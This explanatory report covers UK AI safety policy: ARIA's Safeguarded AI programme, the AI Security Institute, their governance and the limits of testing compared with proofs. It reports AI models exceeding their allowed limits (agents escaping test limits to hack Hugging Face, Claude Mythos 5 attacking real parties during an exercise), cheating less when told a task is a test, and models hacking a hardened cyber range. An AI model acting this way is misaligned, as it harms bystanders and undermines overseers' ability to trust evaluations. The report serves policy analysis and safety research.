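# Safeguarded AI and the AI Security Institute in UK AI safety policy

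## What are ARIA, Safeguarded AI and the AI Security Institute, and who controls them?

The UK government funds two separate efforts to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research team inside central government. It evaluates frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, by testing what the models can do on a chosen set of tasks. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme that set out to obtain mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that spends government money on high-risk research and chooses its own programmes.

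Safeguarded AI and the AI Security Institute (AISI) have separate origins, although both came under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. Ministers created AISI and have since renamed it and moved it to another department. ARIA created Safeguarded AI under rules that keep ministers out of such decisions.

### ARIA and its independence

Boris Johnson's government wanted a research funder that would take bigger risks than the existing system. In its notes for the Queen's Speech of December 2019, it promised long-term money for "visionary high-risk, high-payoff" ideas, and by July 2020 it planned to put £800 million into an independent body, according to the explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022). The rough model was DARPA, the US military's research agency. Ministers explained in the UK government's *Advanced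 Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) that they intended the new body to complement UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder. For the financial year 2025/26, DSIT allocated £8.8 billion to UKRI and £184 million to ARIA.

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) established ARIA. Section 3 allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". If a Safeguarded AI plan does not work, ARIA can therefore abandon it without failing in its legal duty.

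Programme directors, who are scientists and engineers hired by ARIA for a limited term, make most of the decisions about what to fund. A director starts from a broad area of research, which ARIA calls an opportunity space, and writes a programme thesis, which sets out the programme's aims and reasoning. ARIA then pays teams in universities and companies to do the work. In September 2026 ARIA was recruiting its third cohort of directors, to start in May 2027.

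DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which the department and the agency agreed with the Treasury's approval, limits how far ministers can interfere. It states that "ARIA, not ministers" would decide the portfolio of programmes, and that people with the relevant technical expertise would allocate money to projects. ARIA also controls what it announces and when, though it tries to give the department advance notice of large funding decisions.

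Ministers do hold other levers, and the Act contains most of them:

- The Secretary of State appoints the chair and the other non-executive board members, who must form a majority. The one exception is the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who sits on the board by right.
- The Secretary of State can remove those appointees on any grounds that he or she "considers appropriate".
- The chair picks the executives, and the Secretary of State can refuse consent only for reasons of national security.
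- The Secretary of State can give ARIA directions in the interests of national security, and ARIA must obey them.
- The government's grants to ARIA can carry conditions, and ARIA must hand over information that the Secretary of State requests about it, with exceptions for data protection and legal privilege.

Abolishing ARIA is harder, because ministers cannot dissolve it by regulation until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and even then both Houses of Parliament would have to approve.

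However, the Act does not forbid a minister to favour or block a programme. The "not ministers" rule appears only in the framework agreement, which the parties agreed conveys no legal powers or responsibilities. In practice, ARIA's freedom over its programmes rests on a political promise. Sarah Hodgetts, the official who led the plans for the agency, said in 2022 that ministers in Westminster and the devolved governments had "signed in blood" to protect it from interference (Research Professional News, *Officials are “trying to protect” new agency from themselves*). A minister could still try to steer ARIA by attaching conditions to its grant or replacing its board, but either move would be visible, which is probably better protection than the promise.

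ARIA accounts for its spending mainly after the money is spent. Its chief executive is also its accounting officer, the person who answers to Parliament for the propriety and value of its spending. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the UK's public audit office, examines the accounts each year, and ministers lay them before Parliament with an annual report. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) went through this process in July 2025. The agency must name the recipients of its programme funding, except where national security is at stake, and it publishes quarterly lists of contracts and grants. But the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to ARIA, so outsiders cannot compel it to explain why it backed one proposal over another.

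The government has even less control over ARIA's spending in advance. The framework agreement required Treasury approval for a single business case covering ARIA's whole first multi-year settlement, and ARIA did not have to submit another for each programme. It does need approval for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", a standard Treasury test, but DSIT accepted that novel or contentious research would not count as such spending.

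Safeguarded AI is a British bet on mathematical safety in the sense that British public money funds it. But ARIA made the judgement that the idea deserved £59 million, and no minister had to agree.

### Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, a software engineer widely known as "davidad", began the Safeguarded AI programme after spending five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is trustworthy. The programme has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its £59 million is about 7% of ARIA's £800 million in funding. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI agent act only after a proof that the action was safe enough, but ARIA dropped that plan in November 2025. The programme now concentrates on tools that AI agents can use for formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a stated requirement, with a computer checking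 each step of the proof. Dalrymple has since become the programme's Technical Advisor. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it as Technical Specialist since before it began, is now Programme Director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, has held two roles that accounts sometimes confuse. In November 2023 the government commissioned him to chair an international "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which was unconnected to ARIA, as a minister told the Lords in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He became scientific director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in August 2024. ARIA's current programme page does not mention him, which suggests but does not confirm that he no longer holds the role.

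### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. The taskforce, later known as the Frontier AI Taskforce, gave demonstrations of AI risks at the summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Around the time of the summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it presented as the first of its kind in the world.

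The institute's first remit, as described in the UK Parliament statement, ran from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to the possible loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its stated focus to serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks, crime, and help with chemical or biological weapons, dropping bias and freedom of speech. These changes needed no vote in Parliament because AISI has no statute of its own, whereas ministers would need legislation to change ARIA's functions.

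AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. DSIT allocated it £66 million for 2025/26, a little over a third of what ARIA received for all its programmes. Safeguarded AI's £59 million, spread evenly over roughly three and a half years, comes to about £17 million a year, or a quarter of AISI's allocation. Actual spending will not be even, but the order of magnitude is clear enough. Britain has put much more money into testing than into the search for guarantees.

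AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, or to delay or forbid a release. Its access rests on a promise made at Bletchley, where the companies present agreed to let the institute test their frontier models before deployment, and companies can decline. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, did not submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. The refusal led to fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier AI. It shows that AISI can test an unreleased model only while the developer is willing, though one refusal does not show that voluntary access has collapsed. ARIA's researchers, who build open-source tools, do not depend on such permission.

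On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new statutory requirements. Writing to a different committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) did not commit to legislation, saying only that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

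### The July 2026 break-up of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in his first week. The Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). A new AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, will lead the government's overall AI strategy with support from a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while the culture department took over digital government and online safety.

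The Cabinet Office did not mention ARIA in its July fact sheet. Chris McDonald, the science minister, has since written to Onwurah, on 18 September, that the new business department is "responsible for sponsorship of ARIA" (McDonald, 2026), and ARIA's website confirms this. ARIA and the AI Security Institute therefore now report to different departments, and the business department is responsible for keeping the promises of non-interference that DSIT made in 2023.

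McDonald was writing about a case that gives a rare view of how ministers deal with ARIA in practice. Matt Clifford, the agency's founding chair and the main author of the UK's AI strategy, had accepted a job at Anthropic. Officials learned of it on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August so that he could remain as chair. The news became public on 2 September. Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest", and Clifford resigned within days, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported. McDonald let him stay until 6 November under stricter terms. Clifford could not take part in decisions that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, ARIA could not agree partnerships with the company in that period, and the agency had to report to the department every fortnight. The department also took over the search for a successor. Ministers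 used the power that the Act gives them over who chairs ARIA, and did not intervene in its choice of programmes.

The correspondence is also the best evidence so far of how the break-up affects coordination. Onwurah asked about AI safety and ARIA in one letter to one minister. McDonald answered the part about ARIA and told her that the AI minister would reply separately on safety. Under DSIT, a single Secretary of State was responsible for both subjects.

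Critics of the break-up expected this. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT could consider AI "in the round", whereas the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments without a united department behind him. She was writing mainly about digital government, but her point also applies to safety research. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, judged AI policy the most fragmented area and questioned how much of it the minister would oversee day to day. One consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

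The government argued that technology is not a separate sector and belongs inside the departments that use it. Howse and Figueiredo (2026) report in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* that supporters also expect a more coordinated approach in time. These arguments have some merit for AISI, which has no legal powers and must rely on persuasion. It may persuade better from the prime minister's side of government than from a young ministry. The benefit to ARIA in its dealings with AISI is less clear.

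The loss is easy to overstate, though. DSIT had no power to choose ARIA's programmes, so it could never have ordered ARIA to fit Safeguarded AI around AISI's work. It could offer ordinary contact, because its sponsorship team was responsible for keeping ARIA informed of relevant government policy and AISI was part of the same department. The equivalent team in the business department will have to learn about AI policy from the Cabinet Office.

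Parliamentary oversight has also changed. The Commons business committee now leads on the new department and its associated bodies, including ARIA, while Onwurah's committee returns to an official remit that covers only the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). Onwurah, who asked about AISI's voluntary access and ARIA's chair in the same letter, no longer has either body in her committee's formal remit.

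## How does a safety guarantee differ from a safety test?

In a safety test, testers observe an AI system in a sample of situations and infer how it will behave elsewhere. A safety guarantee, as Dalrymple conceived it when he designed Safeguarded AI, is a proof that covers every situation a mathematical model of the environment allows. Testers go wrong if their sample is too small or too unlike real use, whereas a guarantee fails if the mathematical model does not match the world.

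Dalrymple set out the idea in version 1 of ARIA's programme thesis and, three months later, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper with 16 co-authors, including Bengio and Ammann. The paper used the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of methods with three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces evidence that the AI system meets the specification within the model. The gatekeeper was ARIA's plan for building such a system.

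### The gatekeeper, step by step

As ARIA described it in the thesis, the process would have gone roughly like this:

1. Experts in a field, such as grid engineers, work with AI to write a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the environment. The AI can pull data out of spreadsheets and scientific papers and suggest equations. Teams of people audit the result, because everything later depends on it.
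2. The people whom the system will affect agree on a safety specification, which is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It is often an upper limit on the probability of harm.
3. An AI system proposes a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, together with a proof certificate.
4. A small program checks the certificate and accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the AI gets a counterexample or an error message and tries again.
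5. Once the policy is running, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If reality departs from the model, a backup controller takes over. It does the job less well but stays safe in a wider range of situations.

This design is attractive because it lets people use an AI system they do not trust. Finding a proof may take a huge search, but checking one is easy, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. People need to understand that code, but not the proof or the AI that found it.

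The boundary between proof and test is less sharp in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests. Levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every possible input if they ran for ever, and level 8 also measures how much remains uncovered. Level 9 is the first to set a firm upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but ARIA was willing to fund work at level 7.

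### An illustrative example: balancing an electricity grid

ARIA listed grid balancing among its possible demonstrations. The details and figures below are illustrative.

Suppose an AI controller decides every minute how much power to draw from gas plants and batteries, so that supply matches demand. A mismatch shifts the grid's frequency from its normal value, and a large enough shift causes blackouts. The world model contains the equations for power flow, how fast each plant can change its output, and ranges for wind, sunshine and demand. The specification requires the chance of the frequency leaving a safe band on any given day to be at most one in a million.

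Nobody can simulate every possible day, so the certificate has to cover all of them at once. One way is to supply a function, B, that gives each possible state of the grid a danger score of zero or more. The checker then confirms three facts about B within the world model:

- B is at most 0.000001 when the day begins.
- B is at least 1 in every state where the frequency is outside the safe band.
- On average, B never rises from one minute to the next, whatever the weather and demand do within the model's ranges.

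A score that starts at one in a million and never rises on average has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching 1. The specification therefore holds for every day the model allows, including days no engineer has imagined.

Suppose that thousands of households have fitted solar panels that all switch off at the same dip in frequency, and the model doesn't include this. (ARIA named new rooftop solar as a reason network models go out of date.) The readings move outside the predicted range, and the monitor hands over to a backup controller that keeps more gas plants running in reserve. That wastes fuel but gives the grid more room for error. The handover works only if the monitor has enough warning, which a fault that spreads in seconds might not give.

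### What an AISI test measures

AISI measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which it describes as simulated networks built by experts. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports AISI's newest results, from 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. Unlike an earlier range that a model first completed in April, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

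*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture. Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login details. It had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network, and AISI gave it only that objective.

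OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the 12th. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI listed many caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and its software predated September 2026. A configuration mistake in the range's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These are good reasons not to treat the result as a forecast of attacks on real companies, most of which have larger and messier networks. They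 cast little doubt on the central finding that two models can break into a hardened network without human help.

Twelve runs are enough for that finding. If a model's true success rate under these conditions were below 78%, it would succeed 12 times out of 12 less than 5% of the time. But tests are much worse at ruling out a danger than at revealing one. Even if all 12 runs had failed, the model might still be able to succeed one time in five, because a model with that success rate would fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

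### How much confidence can each method give?

If a system goes through n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. (The bound p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.) So 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and showing that it is at most one in a million takes about 3 million. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 3 million runs would cost about $500 million.

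Dalrymple and colleagues use a looser version of this reasoning. They write that if a driverless car covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. The "probably" is needed because a car that fails exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. They add that the record may become unreliable if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

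A proof can deliver one in a million directly, as in the grid example, but only if the model is right. The overall bound is:

chance of harm ≤ chance that the model is wrong + chance of harm if the model is right

With a 2% chance that the grid model is wrong, this comes to 2% plus 0.0001%, or about 2%. Blackouts may be rarer than one day in fifty, because a wrong model may do no damage. But the proof does not cover what happens when the model is wrong, so it cannot support a lower figure.

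Small chances of error also add up over time. According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. A grid controller that acts every minute takes 1,440 steps a day, so an ε of one in 70,000 lowers the guarantee to about 98% over a day.

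For this reason, "non-empirical" only partly describes Safeguarded AI. The proof needs no data, but engineers have to test the world model against records of how the grid behaves. To claim a one-in-a-million risk overall, they would need to be more than 99.9999% sure of the model, which is about as hard to establish by observation as the original claim.

The guarantee still has an advantage here, because engineers have tested the equations of power flow for generations and those tests remain useful for each new controller. Evaluators have to start again with each new AI model, and a model, unlike a power line, may behave differently when it is being tested.

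### Models that suspect a test

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, which evaluators have long struggled to achieve. ARIA objected in the thesis that an evaluation covers a finite set of questions, while users can phrase requests in countless other ways and build a model into larger systems that no one has tested. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its precautions within a day.

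A newer problem is that the model may recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that the model mistakes the test for real use, although the figure does not show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion.

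There is less evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's own audits, in which a reviewer had access to the model's internal states. The reviewer found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the size or even the direction of the effect.

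In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and telling a model about a test is different from letting it guess. Still, if the result holds more widely, clean test results are less reliable evidence of how a model behaves outside tests. More trials would not help, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass 3 million of them, and the 3/n bound would still apply only to its behaviour under test.

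AISI has a partial answer from an accident in its own testing. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

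This seems right for bad results, but it does nothing to restore the value of good ones. The incident also shows a strength of tests, because people could recognise that attacking bystanders was wrong without first writing a formal specification against it.

A proof addresses test awareness by covering every situation in the world model. As long as the world model includes the situations that matter, there is no unchecked situation in which the policy could behave differently.

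### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

Critics of guaranteed safety mostly doubt that last condition. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. It added that even with complete rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove anything strong about an AI system in the real world.

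Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied under Dickson's essay that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have reliable formal models of higher-level things such as fluids and materials. His more important point was that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems from the start so that their safety is provable.

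The second point is strong for software and machines. The first helps much less than it seems to, because the laws of physics alone are not enough to work out which molecules are toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that this also requires facts about human cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals called for something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

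How hard a safety guarantee is to obtain depends largely on what it has to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one of the easy early targets as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list, the proof is mostly about software that compares sequences. Proving that a new sequence is harmless to people would require biological knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing.

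The same difficulty arises with computers. Another commenter on Dickson's essay accepted that a program could carry a proof of its own correct behaviour, but asked how anyone would prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The specification would have to list the ways the rest of the world can break. Omohundro replied by describing a narrower aim, protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. That is more achievable, but it does not address what an AI system might do outside the protected infrastructure.

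People are harder to model than machines. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and suggest describing a set of things people might do and requiring the policy to be safe for all of them. On the grid, the policy would have to be safe for any level of demand within a wide range. This makes the controller more cautious. The wider the range, the more reserve power it must hold, and if the range is wide enough, no useful policy passes the check.

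Safety guarantees are harder still to give for general-purpose chat models. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what each user will do with the advice. A simpler measure could stand in for harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a powerful system may satisfy the measure without avoiding the harm. They also considered requiring the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but no one has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs.

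ARIA's criteria for early demonstrations ruled out fields that lack a solid scientific consensus or are too sensitive to starting conditions to predict. Electricity grids and phone networks could qualify, but not open-ended conversation. AISI mostly tests general-purpose models, which are the hardest to prove safe, so for now proofs and tests are rarely competing options for the same system.

Defenders of guarantees have two broader replies. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, and explicit assumptions make the monitor possible, but they can still be false. The second is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must exist. I find this less convincing, because a plan can adapt as it goes and has to work only once, while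 a guarantee has to hold every time.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark concluded that human-level AI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison partly weakens his case, because drug regulators get their numbers from clinical trials, which are tests.

### What AI-written proofs change

For decades the most practical objection to formal verification was the amount of work it took. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised labour. They expected AI to take over much of this work, and Omohundro cited predictions that AI would match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026.

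AI has since gone well beyond that. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, the mathematician of the title, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released the proof on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No one has to read all those lines to trust the result, which is the principle behind ARIA's small checker. The old objection that proofs take too much labour to write is now much weaker.

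Some statements may be too hard to prove. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of an AI system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This limit applies to the worst cases, and ARIA had planned to use neural networks to guide the search through such problems. In version 2 of the thesis, from May 2026, ARIA accepted that a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. It looks instead to certificates like the function B, which an AI can learn and a small program can check.

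But the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually convenient thing to prove, because its statement is short, mathematicians agree on exactly what it says, and it makes no claim about the physical world. A proof about a grid controller depends on a long description of power stations, weather and customers, and on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. A checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from that description, but not that the description is true.

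ARIA makes the same point in version 2, writing that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI takes over the proving. AI can help with those too, for instance by finding cases where two draft specifications conflict. People would still have to decide which draft matches what they intended, and to check assumptions such as how many of the solar panels switch off at once.

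## What part did Safeguarded AI have at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and in government strategy?

Safeguarded AI had no official role at either of the first two AI safety summits. ARIA attended the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but did not announce the programme until April 2024. ARIA was not on the participants list for the second, in Seoul in May 2024. The idea of guaranteed safety came up around both meetings, mostly through scientists. Ministers concentrated on testing, and in October 2026 they gave AISI another £120 million as part of an AI security package that did not include ARIA.

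### Bletchley, November 2023

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes ARIA as one of 46 organisations under "Academia and civil society". The list does not name individuals, so it does not show who represented ARIA or what they discussed. ARIA's representatives could not have presented Safeguarded AI as a running programme, because even the thesis did not appear until February 2024. They may have discussed the idea informally, but the published roundtable summaries do not mention it.

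The summit's main results were political agreements and plans for testing. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a first shared account of the risks of frontier AI, according to the ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The UK launched AISI and commissioned Bengio's "State of the Science" report. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes a testing agreement between ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies, in which governments accepted an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new body the job of ensuring that Britain and the world were "not caught off guard" by progress in AI. AISI's *First AI Safety Summit* says that leaders and companies agreed on the significance of the risks and "the importance of testing".

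The roundtable on what scientists should do about AI came closest to ARIA's idea. Dame Angela McLean, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired it. The summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) begins "Current models are not the answer" and calls for a lot of research on new architectures "engineered to be safe by design". The group wanted AI researchers to learn from safety engineering and to build in off switches that nobody can remove, and it recommended "spreading our bets given the uncertainty".

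McLean's post gave her a seat on ARIA's board, so she is a plausible link between the agency and this discussion. But the government did not attribute the points to individuals, and the summary does not mention ARIA, mathematical proof or numerical limits on risk. "Safe by design" can mean something much weaker than a guarantee, such as an off switch. The same group said the scientific community's role was to "design the tests to demonstrate safety for policymakers". The government published all the summaries as chair of the summit and stated that they were not UK policy.

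Other roundtables put more weight on testing. Participants in one, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for rigorous tests in secure conditions. They also noted that models can connect to so many other systems that it is hard to anticipate the results before release. Participants in a session chaired by Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wanted standard benchmarks from trusted third parties such as the new British and American institutes. The UK government published the second day's summaries under the same title. They cover AISI and Bengio's report but not safer designs.

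### The launch of Safeguarded AI, April 2024

ARIA announced the programme on 11 April 2024, five months after Bletchley and six weeks before Seoul. In TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), Dalrymple repeated his objection that the big AI companies' approaches "rely on finite samples". Purely academic methods such as formal logic would require researchers to build AI capabilities almost from scratch. The gatekeeper was meant to combine the power of frontier models with mathematical reasoning.

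Dalrymple's precedent was HACMS, a US programme run by DARPA that had used formal verification to build a quadcopter TNW called "unhackable". Dalrymple was more careful, and said the proof held only under assumptions about how far and how fast an attacker could interfere with the physical machine.

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) promised £59 million over four years, beginning with a £3.5 million call for proposals. It argued that safer AI could also save money, because balancing Britain's electricity grid had cost £7 billion in 2022/23 and even small improvements would be worth a lot. It did not mention AISI, Bletchley or any government AI policy, but it did say that current safety techniques "can't be relied upon in isolation", which leaves room for testing alongside proof.

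### Seoul, May 2024

ARIA does not appear in the participants list or the two-day programme for Seoul, both of which the UK government published under the title *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Its absence from the list means little, because Seoul was a much smaller meeting than Bletchley, with nine organisations from academia and civil society, and neither the Royal Society nor the Alan Turing Institute was among them. The programme is better evidence of the organisers' priorities, because it set aside time for participants to "present the work of national AI Safety Institutes".

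In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes and research programmes. This wording is broad enough to cover Safeguarded AI but does not name it. An annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists practical steps such as exchanging evaluations and data sets, and proposes an international network. Neither text refers to quantitative guarantees.

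Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they committed to working out thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. Like ARIA's safety specification, these thresholds would define how much risk is too much. But ministers expected to apply them by measuring what models can do, such as whether one could help someone make a chemical weapon, while ARIA wanted a proof that the system would stay below the limit. The ministers asked for "empirically grounded" measures and more data, and did not mention proof.

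The British announcements in Seoul were about AISI. Donelan offered up to £8.5 million in grants for research on "systemic" safety, meaning how society can withstand harms such as deepfakes and cyber-attacks. AISI would run the scheme with UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. She said evaluation systems were now in place, so the next phase was "making AI safe across the whole of society". Donelan did not mention ARIA in that announcement or in the closing one, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. ARIA would have been an unusual partner for work on deepfakes, but it had just committed about seven times as much to a different kind of safety research.

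Guarantees did come up in one document at the Seoul summit, the interim version of Bengio's report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) confirms that the government presented it there. DSIT's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024) lists "David Dalrymple, Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA)" among its 26 senior advisers, and AISI hosted the secretariat. This is the clearest documented contact between people from ARIA and AISI around the summits.

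Bengio's team wrote in the summary that spot checks help to find weaknesses but "do not provide quantitative safety guarantees". The full text, also published as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), describes research on systems that would be safe by design. Like ARIA, the team saw this approach as attractive because a proof might cover situations that nobody had tested.

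However, the report concluded that useful, provable guarantees were "not possible with general-purpose AI models and methods" at the time, and recommended several overlapping layers of defence instead. It also described how some nuclear regulators set a numerical limit, requiring operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Such a limit allows a public body to decide how much risk is acceptable and outside experts to see what it decided. But the report expressed doubt that harms such as bias and misinformation could be quantified in the same way.

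None of this shows that Dalrymple wrote those passages or that ministers took an interest in them. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any individual adviser, and Bengio had his own reasons to raise the subject. In a 2023 blog post quoted by TNW, he had complained that current methods gave no "quantitative safety guarantees of any kind". He did not join Safeguarded AI until August 2024. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* came out in the same month as the summit, but the Seoul agreements do not mention it, and the date alone is not evidence of a connection.

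### AISI and ARIA in government strategy

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept AISI and gave it a place in its economic plans. In February 2025 Peter Kyle told the UK Parliament that the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published the month before, would create one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation. "None of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks," he added, giving this as a reason for renaming AISI. He thus treated safety as a condition for growth and AISI as the body that would address the risks. Kyle described its method as "scientifically informed tests" in cooperation with the companies, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

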